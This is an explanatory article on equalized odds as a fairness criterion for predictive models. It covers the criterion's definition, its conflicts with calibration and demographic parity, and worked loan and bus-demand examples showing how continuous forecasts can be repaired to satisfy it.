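# Equalized odds for continuous predictions: definitions, tests and rival extensions

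## The original definition of equalized odds

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for predictive models. A model meets it when its predictions are statistically independent of a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, among cases with the same true outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named the criterion and gave it its general form, although researchers on educational testing had worked with closely related criteria in the 1970s.

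Suppose a lender has to decide which loan applications to approve. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The features, X, are what the lender knows beforehand. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists credit history, income, employment status and requested loan size among the usual ones. A model uses these features to compute a prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is 1 for predicted repayment and 0 for predicted default, and the lender approves everyone with a 1. The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic that should not unfairly influence the prediction. In this example it is race, coded 0 and 1 for two groups.

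Other features can stand in for A even after it is deleted from the model's inputs. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to any one website reveals very little about a person's sex but many visits together can identify it quite accurately. Equalized odds therefore applies to the predictions, whatever inputs the model uses.

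### Independence, and independence given the outcome

Two quantities are independent when knowing one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. For the prediction and the sensitive attribute this is written Ŷ ⊥ A, and it means that

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ) for every prediction ŷ and every group a,

where the vertical bar stands for "given". At the lender's office it would mean the same approval rate in both groups.

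Two quantities are conditionally independent if they are independent among people who share the same value of a third quantity, for each of its values. For example, shoe size and reading skill are correlated among schoolchildren, but hardly at all among children of the same age. For loans, the third quantity is the outcome Y, which is whether the applicant repays or defaults. If knowing an applicant's group A gives no information about the prediction Ŷ among repayers, and none among defaulters, then Ŷ is independent of A given Y, written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

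"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (2016) says in Definition 2.1 that a predictor Ŷ satisfies equalized odds with respect to a protected attribute A and an outcome Y if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. Average predictions may still differ between groups, but only as a result of differences in their outcomes.

Written out for two groups, the condition is

A predictor Ŷ satisfies equalized odds with respect to a binary protected attribute A and an outcome Y if P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = 1) for every ŷ and y.

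When predictions and outcomes are both yes-or-no, equalized odds gives four equations, but two are redundant because the chance of a predicted default is one minus the chance of a predicted repayment. The remaining equation for y = 1 requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the share of repayers whom the model correctly marks as repayers. The one for y = 0 requires them to have the same false positive rate, which is the share of defaulters whom the model wrongly marks as repayers.

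Suppose the lender has records on 1,000 past applicants from each group and knows whether each one repaid. The counts are invented.

| Group | Outcome | Applicants | Predicted to repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Repaid | 800 | 720 | 90% (true positive) |
| A = 0 | Defaulted | 200 | 80 | 40% (false positive) |
| A = 1 | Repaid | 500 | 390 | 78% (true positive) |
| A = 1 | Defaulted | 500 | 50 | 10% (false positive) |

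The model is right about 840 people in each group, so a comparison of overall accuracy would show no difference. But it violates equalized odds for both repayers and defaulters. It wrongly refuses 22% of repayers in group 1, against 10% in group 0, and a defaulter in group 0 is four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group 1.

### Equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker, one-sided version for cases where one outcome is the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Equal opportunity requires only that

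P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but it places no requirement on those who would default. In the table, the lender would have to close the gap between 90% and 78% but could leave the one between 40% and 10%. Equal opportunity therefore depends on which outcome is labeled 1, while equalized odds is the same under either labeling because it constrains both rates. Analysts who predict defaults often code default as the "positive" case, which, as *Classification* warns, swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

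Hardt and colleagues compared the two criteria using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a modelled lender for whom a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With a single score cutoff for everyone, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under equal opportunity, with a separate cutoff for each group, the lender kept 92.8%. Under equalized odds it kept 80.2% and had to decide some cases at random. The two criteria gave different profits because the scores predicted default better for white applicants than for the others. Equal opportunity still lets a lender exploit that better accuracy, whereas equalized odds makes it classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. These figures come from one data set and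 one assumed lender, so the ordering is more informative than the percentages.

### Why condition on the outcome

Demographic parity, the older and simpler criterion, requires Ŷ to be independent of A, without conditioning on the outcome. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds to address their two objections to demographic parity.

One complaint about demographic parity is that it can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor. In the table, 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 repaid. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those 800 and 500 people, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds never rules out a perfect predictor. If Ŷ = Y, every repayer gets a 1 and every defaulter a 0, so the prediction is constant among repayers and among defaulters and cannot depend on group. *FairReweighing* (2025), which presents a method for training fair regression models, adopts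 the criterion for this reason. However, satisfying equalized odds can show little about a lender, because one who refuses everybody also makes a constant prediction and so satisfies it.

The other complaint is that demographic parity can hold while one group gets much worse treatment. A lender could choose carefully among applicants in group 0 and approve people in group 1 more or less at random, at the same overall rate. This can happen unintentionally, simply because the lender has little data on group 1. *Classification* gives a hiring example in which the carelessly chosen recruits then do worse on the job, and their group acquires a bad track record. Equalized odds rules this out because it requires good risks to be approved at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for bad risks.

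Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives lenders a reason to collect better data. When a model predicts poorly for a small group, a lender who only maximises profit may make the most money by turning that group's members away. Under equalized odds, they argue, the lender bears the cost of the uncertainty and can reduce it by improving the data.

Critics reply that when groups differ in how often they repay, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for each group, so equalizing the rates makes predictions worse than necessary for some people. The textbook's answer is that unequal error rates at least show whom the mistakes harm, and that publishing them puts pressure on the decision maker to improve the model. This is a good reason to measure error rates by group, but a weaker reason to require equal rates when better data isn't available.

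Sufficiency, a third criterion, reverses the conditioning by requiring Y to be independent of A given Ŷ, so that a given prediction implies the same distribution of outcomes in every group. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) associates equalized odds with the perspective of the person being assessed and sufficiency with that of the decision maker, who sees only the prediction and wants to know what it indicates about the outcome. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

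Imperfect predictors usually cannot satisfy equalized odds together with demographic parity or sufficiency. Suppose the lender instead approves 450 of the repayers and 200 of the defaulters in group 1. Both groups then have approval rates of 90% for repayers and 40% for defaulters, so equalized odds holds. But 80% of group 0 gets a loan and only 65% of group 1, so demographic parity fails. Sufficiency also fails, because 90% of approved applicants repay in group 0 and about 69% in group 1.

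### What a test on three variables leaves out

Checking equalized odds requires only the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, which is how often each combination of the three occurs. For the lender, this means eight counts. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, since they do not use the features or the model's inner workings. Outsiders can therefore audit a proprietary credit score using only the scores, the outcomes and the group labels.

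Some morally important differences do not show up in the joint distribution of the score, the protected attribute and the outcome. The 2016 paper proves this with two scenarios. In the first, an applicant's financial activity is related to race only through repayment, and the most accurate score adds a bonus or penalty for race, or for a proxy such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, which looks like profiling. In the second, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which is correlated with race, and the most accurate score is wealth. Many people would not call that score discriminatory in itself. Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the joint distribution of score, race and repayment is identical in the two scenarios. Both scores therefore fail equalized odds, and no other oblivious test could tell them apart. In the wealth scenario, the score adjusted to satisfy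 equalized odds equals wealth minus a term for race, which the paper describes as a form of "corrective discrimination".

For this reason the three authors offered their criterion as a way to find and measure possible problems. They did not regard the result as proof that a predictor is fair or unfair.

The criterion also treats the recorded outcome as the truth. In the credit-score study, Y was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account known to the credit bureau within the next 18 to 24 months. At the usual cutoff score of 620, the rate of such defaults was 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was around 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a lender who used the narrower measure would count different people as defaulters,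 and could reach a different conclusion about whether the same score satisfies equalized odds.

The problem is worse when the recorded outcome is itself skewed. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a model that predicted patients' future health spending from their past spending, although Black patients had been spending less on care than white patients. Conditioning on spending would compare patients who spent the same amount but may not be equally ill. Recorded demand for transport can also differ from need, because the data carry existing demographic and economic biases, as Yan and Howe point out in *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility*. *Classification* argues that equalized odds does no good when the outcome is inadequate, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate one, it may be better not to use a predictive model at all. The objection is sound, but it applies to any model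 trained on that outcome, with or without a fairness criterion.

### Not only for yes-or-no outcomes

Directly after Definition 2.1, Hardt and colleagues state that equalized odds covers outcomes and protected attributes "taking values in any space", including continuous and structured ones. Many later writers nonetheless treat it as a criterion for classification only, meaning predictions that fall into a few categories. For example, Yan and Howe's *FairST* (2019), on forecasting demand for ride-hailing and similar services, cites the 2016 paper but misdescribes its definition, stating that metrics such as equalized odds "are designed for discrete classification settings".

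The misreading is understandable, because the paper's next sentences single out the binary case as centrally important, and the correction method and credit study that follow both have yes-or-no outcomes. Differing terminology has also contributed to it. The textbook calls the general condition separation, and Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, keeps "equalized odds" for binary classification, though both names stand for the same conditional independence. Yan and Howe were right about the tools. Alekh Agarwal, Miroslav Dudík and Zhiwei Steven Wu observed in *Fair Regression* (2019) that decision makers often rely on estimates of continuous quantities, such as a student's first-year grades, but that methods for making such estimates fair were far more limited than those for classification.

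Historically the real-valued version came first. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found that Nancy Cole had defined the equivalent of equal opportunity in 1973, and that Petersen and Novick had considered the binary form of equalized odds in 1976. But in 1971 Richard Darlington had already examined a criterion for test scores under which group membership has no direct effect on the score once the outcome is taken into account. He expressed it through correlations (ρ):

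ρ(A, score) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(score, Y).

This means that the partial correlation between group and score, given the outcome, is zero. When the three variables follow a joint normal distribution, this is equivalent to conditional independence, and so to equalized odds. If the score tracks the outcome perfectly, the last factor is 1, and the score may be as strongly correlated with group as the outcome is. The weaker the score's correlation with the outcome, the smaller its correlation with group may be. Hardt and colleagues later valued this property.

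Outside the normal case a correlation is not enough, and much more has to match. Let the lender now predict the amount of money that a borrower will pay back. In place of two piles of applicants there is one for every possible amount, and in place of a single approval rate in each pile there is a whole distribution of predictions. Equalized odds requires that

Equalized odds requires that P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | Y = y, A = 1) for every threshold t and every amount y.

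Equal averages do not guarantee equalized odds for continuous predictions. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of New York's audit metrics for hiring software, makes the same point about demographic parity. The average determines the whole distribution of a 0-or-1 prediction, but not of a score from 0 to 100. Making such a score independent of group membership therefore means achieving demographic parity at every possible cutoff.

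Richard Berk and colleagues noted in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) that equalized odds is defined for regression, the prediction of real numbers, but is very hard to check there because each true value may occur only once in the data. If only one borrower repaid exactly $7,412.50, the other group has no borrower with the same true value to compare.

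## What the criterion demands of a continuous prediction

For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, equalized odds is two equations. The definition stays the same when predictions and outcomes take more values, but the number of equations grows quickly, which makes it tempting to require only some of them.

### Several classes

Suppose a bus operator sorts districts into low, medium and high demand, and a model predicts the class of each district. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, write equalized odds for such problems as

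P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j) for every true class j, every predicted class k and every group a.

These probabilities fill a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Equalized odds requires the same matrix in every group. With three classes the matrix has nine cells, but each row sums to one, so two groups have to match on only six rates. With ten classes they have to match on ninety. With two classes the condition reduces to equal true and false positive rates.

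The criterion does not require any class to be treated as the favorable one, which is useful because often no class obviously is. For example, one data set that Boubekraoui and colleagues use records the contraceptive choices of women in Indonesia. Earlier fairness studies had made a value judgment by treating long-term use as the positive outcome.

Some published definitions equalize only part of the matrix. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) includes a multi-class equal opportunity that compares only the diagonals, which show how often the model gets each true class right. Suppose the model classifies 70% of medium-demand districts correctly in both groups, but predicts low demand for the remaining 30% in one group and high demand for the remaining 30% in the other. The diagonals and the overall error rates match, but the mistakes give one group too few buses and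 the other too many. The same paper recommends the full condition for problems where the type of mistake matters, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend within one, two or three years or never. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* points out that an extension by Purificato and colleagues also leaves part of the matrix unconstrained.

*Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) describes equality of the full confusion matrices across groups as the strongest notion of group fairness that depends on those matrices alone. When the matrices are equal, districts with the same true class have the same expected loss in every group, whatever weight one gives to each kind of mistake.

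### A score for a yes-or-no outcome

A lender usually has more than a bare prediction of repayment or default. It has a score, R, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and approves everyone above some cutoff. For Hardt and colleagues, the score meets equalized odds if R is independent of A given Y. Repayers must have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so must defaulters. In terms of cutoffs,

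Equalized odds requires a continuous prediction R to satisfy P(R > t | Y = y, A = 0) = P(R > t | Y = y, A = 1) for both outcomes y and every cutoff t, where Y is the true outcome and A is group membership.

So both the true positive rates and the false positive rates have to match across groups at every cutoff. This is equivalent to requiring the same score distribution in every group for each outcome, because the shares above all possible cutoffs determine a distribution completely. If the score passes, any decision based on the score alone also passes, wherever the lender puts the cutoff. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, call the condition "extremely strong" for this reason.

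Analysts often compare groups by their ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves. Two groups can share a curve even when the score violates equalized odds, and an auditor who compared only the curves, or the areas under them, would then miss the violation. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, group and outcome are each coded −1 or 1, a feature is normally distributed around the outcome with variance 1, and the score is the feature plus the group code. With a cutoff of 0, a lender accepts 98% of repayers and 50% of defaulters in one group, against 50% and 2% in the other. These pairs of rates are different points on the same curve. With a cutoff of 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, the lender accepts 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters in both.

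### Average scores and the conflict with calibration

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied two conditions that are weaker than equalized odds. Balance for the positive class requires people with Y = 1 to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people with Y = 0. Equalized odds implies both conditions, but a score can satisfy both and still violate equalized odds. Suppose every repayer in one group scores 0.7, while half the repayers in the other score 0.5 and half score 0.9. The average is 0.7 in both groups, but a lender using a cutoff of 0.6 accepts all the repayers in the first group and only half of those in the second.

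Even this weaker pair conflicts with calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positive cases, and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg and colleagues note that without calibration, a decision maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group.

Their proof is short. Let p be the share of positive cases in a group. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p. Let u be the average score of negative cases and v that of positive cases, which by the balance conditions are the same in both groups. Then each group satisfies

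(1 − p)u + pv = p.

Take a lender whose two groups repay at rates of 80% and 50%. If u and v are the average scores of defaulters and repayers, the equations are 0.2u + 0.8v = 0.8 and 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5, and their only solution is u = 0 and v = 1. Prediction would therefore have to be perfect, with every defaulter scoring 0 and every repayer scoring 1. The only exception is when both groups have the same repayment rate p. The two equations are then identical, and giving everybody the score p meets all the conditions. The result also holds approximately, in that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal.

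This theorem came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica objected that the tool's errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants, a complaint about balance. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up.

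*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) shows how easily the pattern arises. McNamara trained an ordinary logistic regression on ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, and examined its predictions for people outside the training data.

| | African-American | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reoffence rate | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| Average predicted chance | 55.2% | 40.7% |
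| Average among those who did not reoffend | 47.8% | 36.2% |
| Average among those who did | 61.5% | 47.4% |

The model predicts the overall rate in each group almost correctly. But among people who did not reoffend, it gives African-Americans a predicted chance of reoffending almost 12 percentage points higher than the other group's, and among those who did, 14 points higher. McNamara proved that this disparity is not peculiar to these data. If a score is balanced, the difference between the groups' average scores equals v − u times the difference between their observed rates, where v and u are the average scores of people who did and did not reoffend. For an imperfect score, v − u is below 1, so a balanced score must understate the observed difference. The conflict therefore arises whenever an imperfect score reproduces that difference, even if it is not fully calibrated.

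### A real-valued outcome

When the outcome is itself a quantity, such as the number of trips people in a district take in a day, equalized odds compares districts with the same true demand. At each level of demand y, the distribution of forecasts must have the same average, spread and shape in both groups.

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. An operator forecasts daily trips in two equally large groups of districts. Average demand is 60 trips in one group and 100 in the other, and within each group demand varies around that average with a standard deviation of 20, so its variance is 400. The operator's features, such as weather and local events, explain 60% of this variation. Write m for the group's average demand. Then

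Y = m + S + noise,

where S is the part that the features reveal, with variance 240, and the noise has variance 160. Both have mean zero, follow normal distributions and are independent of each other and of the group.

The most accurate forecast is m + S. It is calibrated. For example, in either group, the districts with a forecast of 80 have an average demand of 80. Its mean squared error of 160 comes entirely from the noise.

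To check equalized odds, start from the true demand and ask what the forecast was. Within a group, S accounts for 240/400 = 0.6 of the variance, so a district whose demand lies y − m above the group's average has, on average, S = 0.6(y − m). The average forecast at true demand y is therefore

m + 0.6(y − m) = 0.6y + 0.4m.

The last term makes the forecast violate equalized odds because it differs between the groups. At a true demand of 80, the forecast averages 48 + 24 = 72 in the low-demand group and 48 + 40 = 88 in the high-demand group. This gap of 16 trips is the same at every y, since it is 0.4 times the 40-trip difference in average demand between the groups.

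At any given y, the forecasts in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 9.8, so the two distributions differ only by a shift of 16 trips. With this shift, a cutoff can affect the groups very differently. If the operator cuts service wherever it forecasts fewer than 70 trips, it cuts service in 42% of the low-demand group's districts whose true demand is 80, but in only 3% of such districts in the other group.

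### Regression to the group mean

The cause is regression to the mean. High demand usually comes partly from things the features reveal and partly from luck, and a forecast can include only the first part. The forecasts therefore err towards the group's own mean. On average, they are too low for districts that turn out to have unusually high demand for their group and too high for those with unusually low demand.

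In the low-demand group, a district with 80 trips is 20 above the average. The features account for 12 of the 20, so the forecast is 8 too low. In the high-demand group, a district with 80 trips is 20 below the average, and the forecast is 8 too high. The two errors add up to the 16-trip difference between the forecasts. McNamara describes this as a form of stereotyping, in which an algorithm that applies group trends to individuals tends to be unfair to those who are atypical of their group. That seems to fit the busy district in the low-demand group. But the operator in this example has no prejudice and knows both group averages exactly, and the error comes only from what the features leave unexplained.

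The gap disappears if the features fully explain demand, or if the groups have the same average demand. These conditions correspond to the two exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues found for scores.

Dropping the group average from the forecast reverses the gap and makes it larger. The forecast 80 + S does not use the group, and so satisfies demographic parity, but at a true demand of 80 it averages 92 in the low-demand group and 68 in the high-demand group, a gap of 24 trips. Equalized odds therefore requires giving the group average some weight, but less than the calibrated forecast gives it.

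### Repairing the forecast

How much less can be worked out exactly for linear forecasts, which have the form

Ŷ = bS + cm + d.

At true demand y, the average of such a forecast is

0.6b(y − m) + cm + d = 0.6by + (c − 0.6b)m + d.

If c = 0.6b, the forecasts at a given y have the same average and the same variance, 96b², in both groups. Since the forecasts are normally distributed, their distributions are then the same, so the forecast meets equalized odds for any b.

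It remains to find the most accurate one. The error Y − Ŷ is now

(1 − 0.6b)m + (1 − b)S + noise − d.

The constant should make the average error zero, so d = 80(1 − 0.6b). As the two group averages lie 20 trips either side of 80, the mean squared error is

400(1 − 0.6b)² + 240(1 − b)² + 160.

This is smallest at b = 1.25, which gives c = 0.75 and d = 20. The best linear forecast that meets equalized odds is

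Ŷ = 1.25S + 0.75m + 20.

At true demand y it averages 0.75y + 20 in both groups.

| True demand | Calibrated forecast, low-demand group | Calibrated forecast, high-demand group | Repaired forecast, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 76 | 65 |
| 80 | 72 | 88 | 80 |
| 100 | 84 | 100 | 95 |

The repaired forecast regresses to the overall mean of 80 instead of each group's own mean, so it over-forecasts the low-demand group by 5 trips on average, predicting 65 where demand averages 60, and under-forecasts the other group by 5. Mean squared error rises from 160 to 200. These group-wide errors account for 25 of the extra 40, and giving S too much weight accounts for the other 15.

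The exaggeration helps, even though the features are no more informative than before, because giving S more weight lets the forecast keep more of the group average without breaking equalized odds. With b = 1, the forecast would have to be S + 0.6m + 32, which misses each group's average by 8 trips and has a mean squared error of 224. Raising b as far as 1.25 reduces the error, because group-wide errors shrink by more than the error from overreacting to the features grows.

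The same adjustment, taken further, removes the group-wide errors altogether. With b = 5/3, the forecast m + (5/3)S averages exactly y at every true demand y, in both groups. It meets equalized odds and reproduces the full gap of 40 trips between the groups, with a mean squared error of about 267. McNamara's theorem rules this out for yes-or-no outcomes, where a score must stay between 0 and 1 and so cannot overshoot. For an unbounded forecast, equalized odds alone does not force the predicted gap to shrink. The repaired forecast has a gap of 30 trips instead of 40 because that is more accurate under the constraint.

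### What the repair does to calibration

The operator has only the forecast when it sends out the buses, and the repaired forecast no longer has the same meaning in both groups. When it predicts 80 trips, demand averages 72 in the low-demand group and 88 in the high-demand group. When true demand was 80, the calibrated forecast averaged these same values in the respective groups.

The effect on individual districts is larger. If F is the calibrated forecast, the repaired forecast is 1.25F − 10 in the low-demand group and 1.25F − 30 in the high-demand group. Two districts with a calibrated forecast of 80 trips, one in each group, therefore receive repaired forecasts of 90 and 70 only because their groups differ. An operator who planned from the repaired forecasts would send more buses to the first district, despite having no reason to expect more passengers there. This is the most serious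 objection to using such a forecast directly for planning. How serious it is depends on whether recorded demand is the right basis for sending buses. If the low-demand group has few recorded trips because it has always had few buses, the extra service may be welcome. Even then, the operator would do better to correct the demand figures than to rely on a forecasting constraint to offset their error by the right amount.

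A better forecast would not avoid the conflict. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) gives a general argument that covers real-valued outcomes. If Ŷ is independent of A given Y, and Y is independent of A given Ŷ, then A is independent of the pair (Ŷ, Y). A is therefore independent of Y, which means that the groups have the same distribution of demand. Inferring that A is independent of the pair also requires that any demand can occur with any forecast, which rules out perfect prediction. The normally distributed noise ensures that the example meets this condition.

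Researchers on educational testing had encountered the same conflict in terms of correlations. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if a common regression line, used to predict later performance from test scores, was consistently too high or too low for some group. Darlington restated this calibration criterion in 1971 as ρ(A, score) = ρ(A, Y) / ρ(score, Y). His own counterpart of equalized odds was ρ(A, score) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(score, Y). The two formulas agree only if the score predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that under Cleary's criterion a less accurate test can be more strongly correlated with group. The reverse is true under Darlington's.

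The districts follow this pattern. Group has a correlation of 0.71 with demand, 0.79 with the calibrated forecast and 0.61 with the repaired forecast. Hardt and colleagues meant the same difference when they wrote that uncertainty leaves the best score "more biased" than the outcome. In the example, part of the burden of that uncertainty falls on the high-demand districts rather than the decision maker, because their repaired forecasts are too low on average.

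### Exact values and bands of values

Sorting real-valued outcomes into classes changes the criterion. The repaired forecast, for example, meets equalized odds exactly. But among districts with a true demand between 70 and 90 trips, demand averages 78.4 in the low-demand group and 81.6 in the high-demand group, because each group's districts cluster around its own overall average. The forecasts rise with demand, so the average forecasts for the two groups also differ, by about 2.4 trips. An analyst who treated this range as a single class would report a violation that does not exist at any exact value of demand.

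Several multi-class data sets were made by dividing a quantity into ranges in this way. Boubekraoui and colleagues use one with 5,875 records of people with Parkinson's disease, sorted into three classes by their score on a symptom rating scale, with age as the sensitive attribute. A model could satisfy equalized odds for these classes without satisfying it for the underlying scores, or the reverse.

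### The general result for Gaussian data

The repair extends to any number of features if the features, the sensitive attribute and the outcome have a joint normal, or Gaussian, distribution. del Barrio and colleagues consider linear forecasts of the form β₀A + βᵀX, where β₀ is the weight on the sensitive attribute and β lists the weights on the features. Since zero covariance given Y then amounts to independence given Y, equalized odds reduces to a single linear equation in the weights,

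βᵀ(Σ_XA Σ_Y − Σ_AY Σ_XY) + β₀(Σ_A Σ_Y − Σ_AY²) = 0,

in which Σ with one subscript is a variance and with two a covariance. The best fair forecast minimizes the mean squared error subject to this equation.

The equation gives the same answer for the districts as before. Let A be the group's average demand minus 80, which is −20 or 20, and let S be the only feature. Then Σ_A = 400, Σ_Y = 800, Σ_AY = 400, Σ_XY = 240 and Σ_XA = 0. The equation becomes −96,000β + 160,000β₀ = 0, so β₀ = 0.6β, which is the earlier condition c = 0.6b. Minimizing the error gives β = 1.25 and β₀ = 0.75.

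Anyone who implements the result should start from this equation, because the explicit solution printed after it is missing a minus sign. The printed solution sets β₀ = βᵀC, where C is the first bracket divided by the second, but the equation implies β₀ = −βᵀC. With the printed sign, both weights are zero for the districts, so the forecast is the same everywhere.

Woodworth and colleagues had already proved in 2017 that, for jointly Gaussian data and squared error, the best of all predictors that meet equalized odds is linear, so in that setting the restriction to linear forecasts costs nothing. They also showed that one can compute the best linear repair from the ordinary linear forecast R̂ without access to the features. With every quantity measured from its mean, the repaired forecast is

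R̂ − α(A − R̂ σ_YA/σ_Y²),

where σ_YA is the covariance of outcome and attribute, σ_Y² is the variance of the outcome, and α depends only on the variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y. For the districts α is 0.5, and the formula again gives 1.25S + 0.75A. An operator who buys its forecasts from a supplier could make this correction itself. The condition behind it, which Woodworth and colleagues call equalized correlations, is Darlington's formula from 1971 written with covariances.

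The Gaussian theorems do not strictly apply to the districts example, because a sensitive attribute with two values cannot be normally distributed. They fit an attribute such as age better. With two groups, the linear equation guarantees only that forecast and group are uncorrelated after adjusting linearly for demand. Full independence given demand holds in the example because demand and signal are normal within each group, with the same variances in both.

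A linear forecast is also no longer quite the best. Any forecast that meets equalized odds here without added randomness must depend on S and the group only through the combination S + 0.6m. That combination also carries some information about which group a district belongs to, and a slightly curved function of it uses this information better than a linear one, lowering the mean squared error from 200 to about 198.5. The improvement is negligible, partly because the example's distributions are tidy.

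## When equalized odds can be met, and what it costs

A fixed formula could repair the district forecast because the signal and the noise were normally distributed, which isn't true of most data. For yes-or-no predictions, Hardt and colleagues found a repair that works on any data, but it decides some cases at random.

### Repairing a yes-or-no prediction

The lender's model approves 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group 0, against 78% and 10% in group 1. The repair leaves the model alone and changes only what the lender does with its output. For each group the lender chooses two probabilities: p, the chance of approving an applicant whom the model marks as a repayer, and q, the chance of approving one whom it marks as a defaulter. The group's new rates are

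new true positive rate = p × (old true positive rate) + q × (1 − old true positive rate),

new false positive rate = p × (old false positive rate) + q × (1 − old false positive rate).

The expected cost of the lender's mistakes is linear in the four probabilities, and so are all the constraints, including the requirement that the groups' new rates match. Finding the best repair is therefore a linear program in four variables, which any standard solver can solve.

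Each group can be shown as a point on a graph, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. As p and q vary between 0 and 1, the point can move anywhere in a parallelogram. The corners are the point for the model's original predictions, the point for the reversed predictions, and the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the lender refuses or approves everybody. Equalized odds requires a point that lies in both groups' parallelograms.

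If all mistakes cost the lender the same, its best common point is where the upper edges of the two parallelograms cross, at a true positive rate of 84.8% and a false positive rate of 37.7%. The lender reaches this point as follows.

| Group | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Approve 94.2% | Refuse all |
| A = 1 | Approve all | Approve 30.7% |

Mistakes rise from 320 to about 462 among the 2,000 applicants. Most of the increase is in group 1, where the lender approves 34 more repayers but also 138 more defaulters.

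Without a lottery, each of the four probabilities must be 0 or 1, which confines each group to the corners of its parallelogram. The two groups share only the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). So a lender who has only these predictions and each applicant's group, and doesn't use a lottery, can meet equalized odds only by giving everyone the same answer.

A lender with a score has more options, because each cutoff gives a different point on the group's ROC curve. Separate cutoffs work wherever the two groups' curves cross, but the curves may cross only at the ends or at a point with poor accuracy. In that case, the lender can choose two cutoffs for a group, refuse everyone below both, approve everyone above both and flip a weighted coin for those in between. This method can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. The best rates that both groups can reach lie along the lower curve, so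 the coin flips apply to the group for whom the score works better. Equalized odds was so expensive in the credit-score study because this method wastes that group's extra accuracy by design.

Fixed cutoffs are enough for equalized odds if the groups have the same ROC curve. They are also enough for equal opportunity if the score is continuous, because only the true positive rates have to match.

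For a yes-or-no outcome, adjusting a good score after training can work as well as building fairness into the training. Hardt and colleagues proved that the lender can derive the best equalized odds predictor from the group and the most accurate unconstrained score. If the score is only approximately the most accurate one, the extra loss is at most a multiple of the largest difference between the two scores' distributions within any group and outcome. The proof depends on the outcome being yes or no, because the chance of repayment is then all that can be learned from the features about whether the borrower will repay. An average of 80 trips, however, does not determine how much demand varies, so an adjustment that uses only the average may discard useful information.

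A repair that starts from only yes-or-no predictions also discards information. Machine-learning researchers Zeyu Tang and Kun Zhang proved that it is equivalent to training under equalized odds with unnecessary extra constraints. In theory, therefore, training with all the features can do better and never does worse. The repair remains in use because it needs no retraining. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), for example, uses it to equalize error rates before adjusting the stakes of the decision.

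### Real-valued predictions without a lottery

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, asked when a fixed function of the features and the sensitive attribute can meet equalized odds, even with unlimited data. They began with a linear model:

X = qA + E_X, H = bA + E_H, Y = cX + dH + E_Y.

X is a feature the forecaster has, and H is a feature nobody recorded. For a bus operator, A might be the share of residents over 65, X the number of jobs nearby and H car ownership. The three E terms are noise, independent of one another and of A. Since H is missing from the data, its noise and the outcome's noise combine into a single term, E = E_Y + dE_H.

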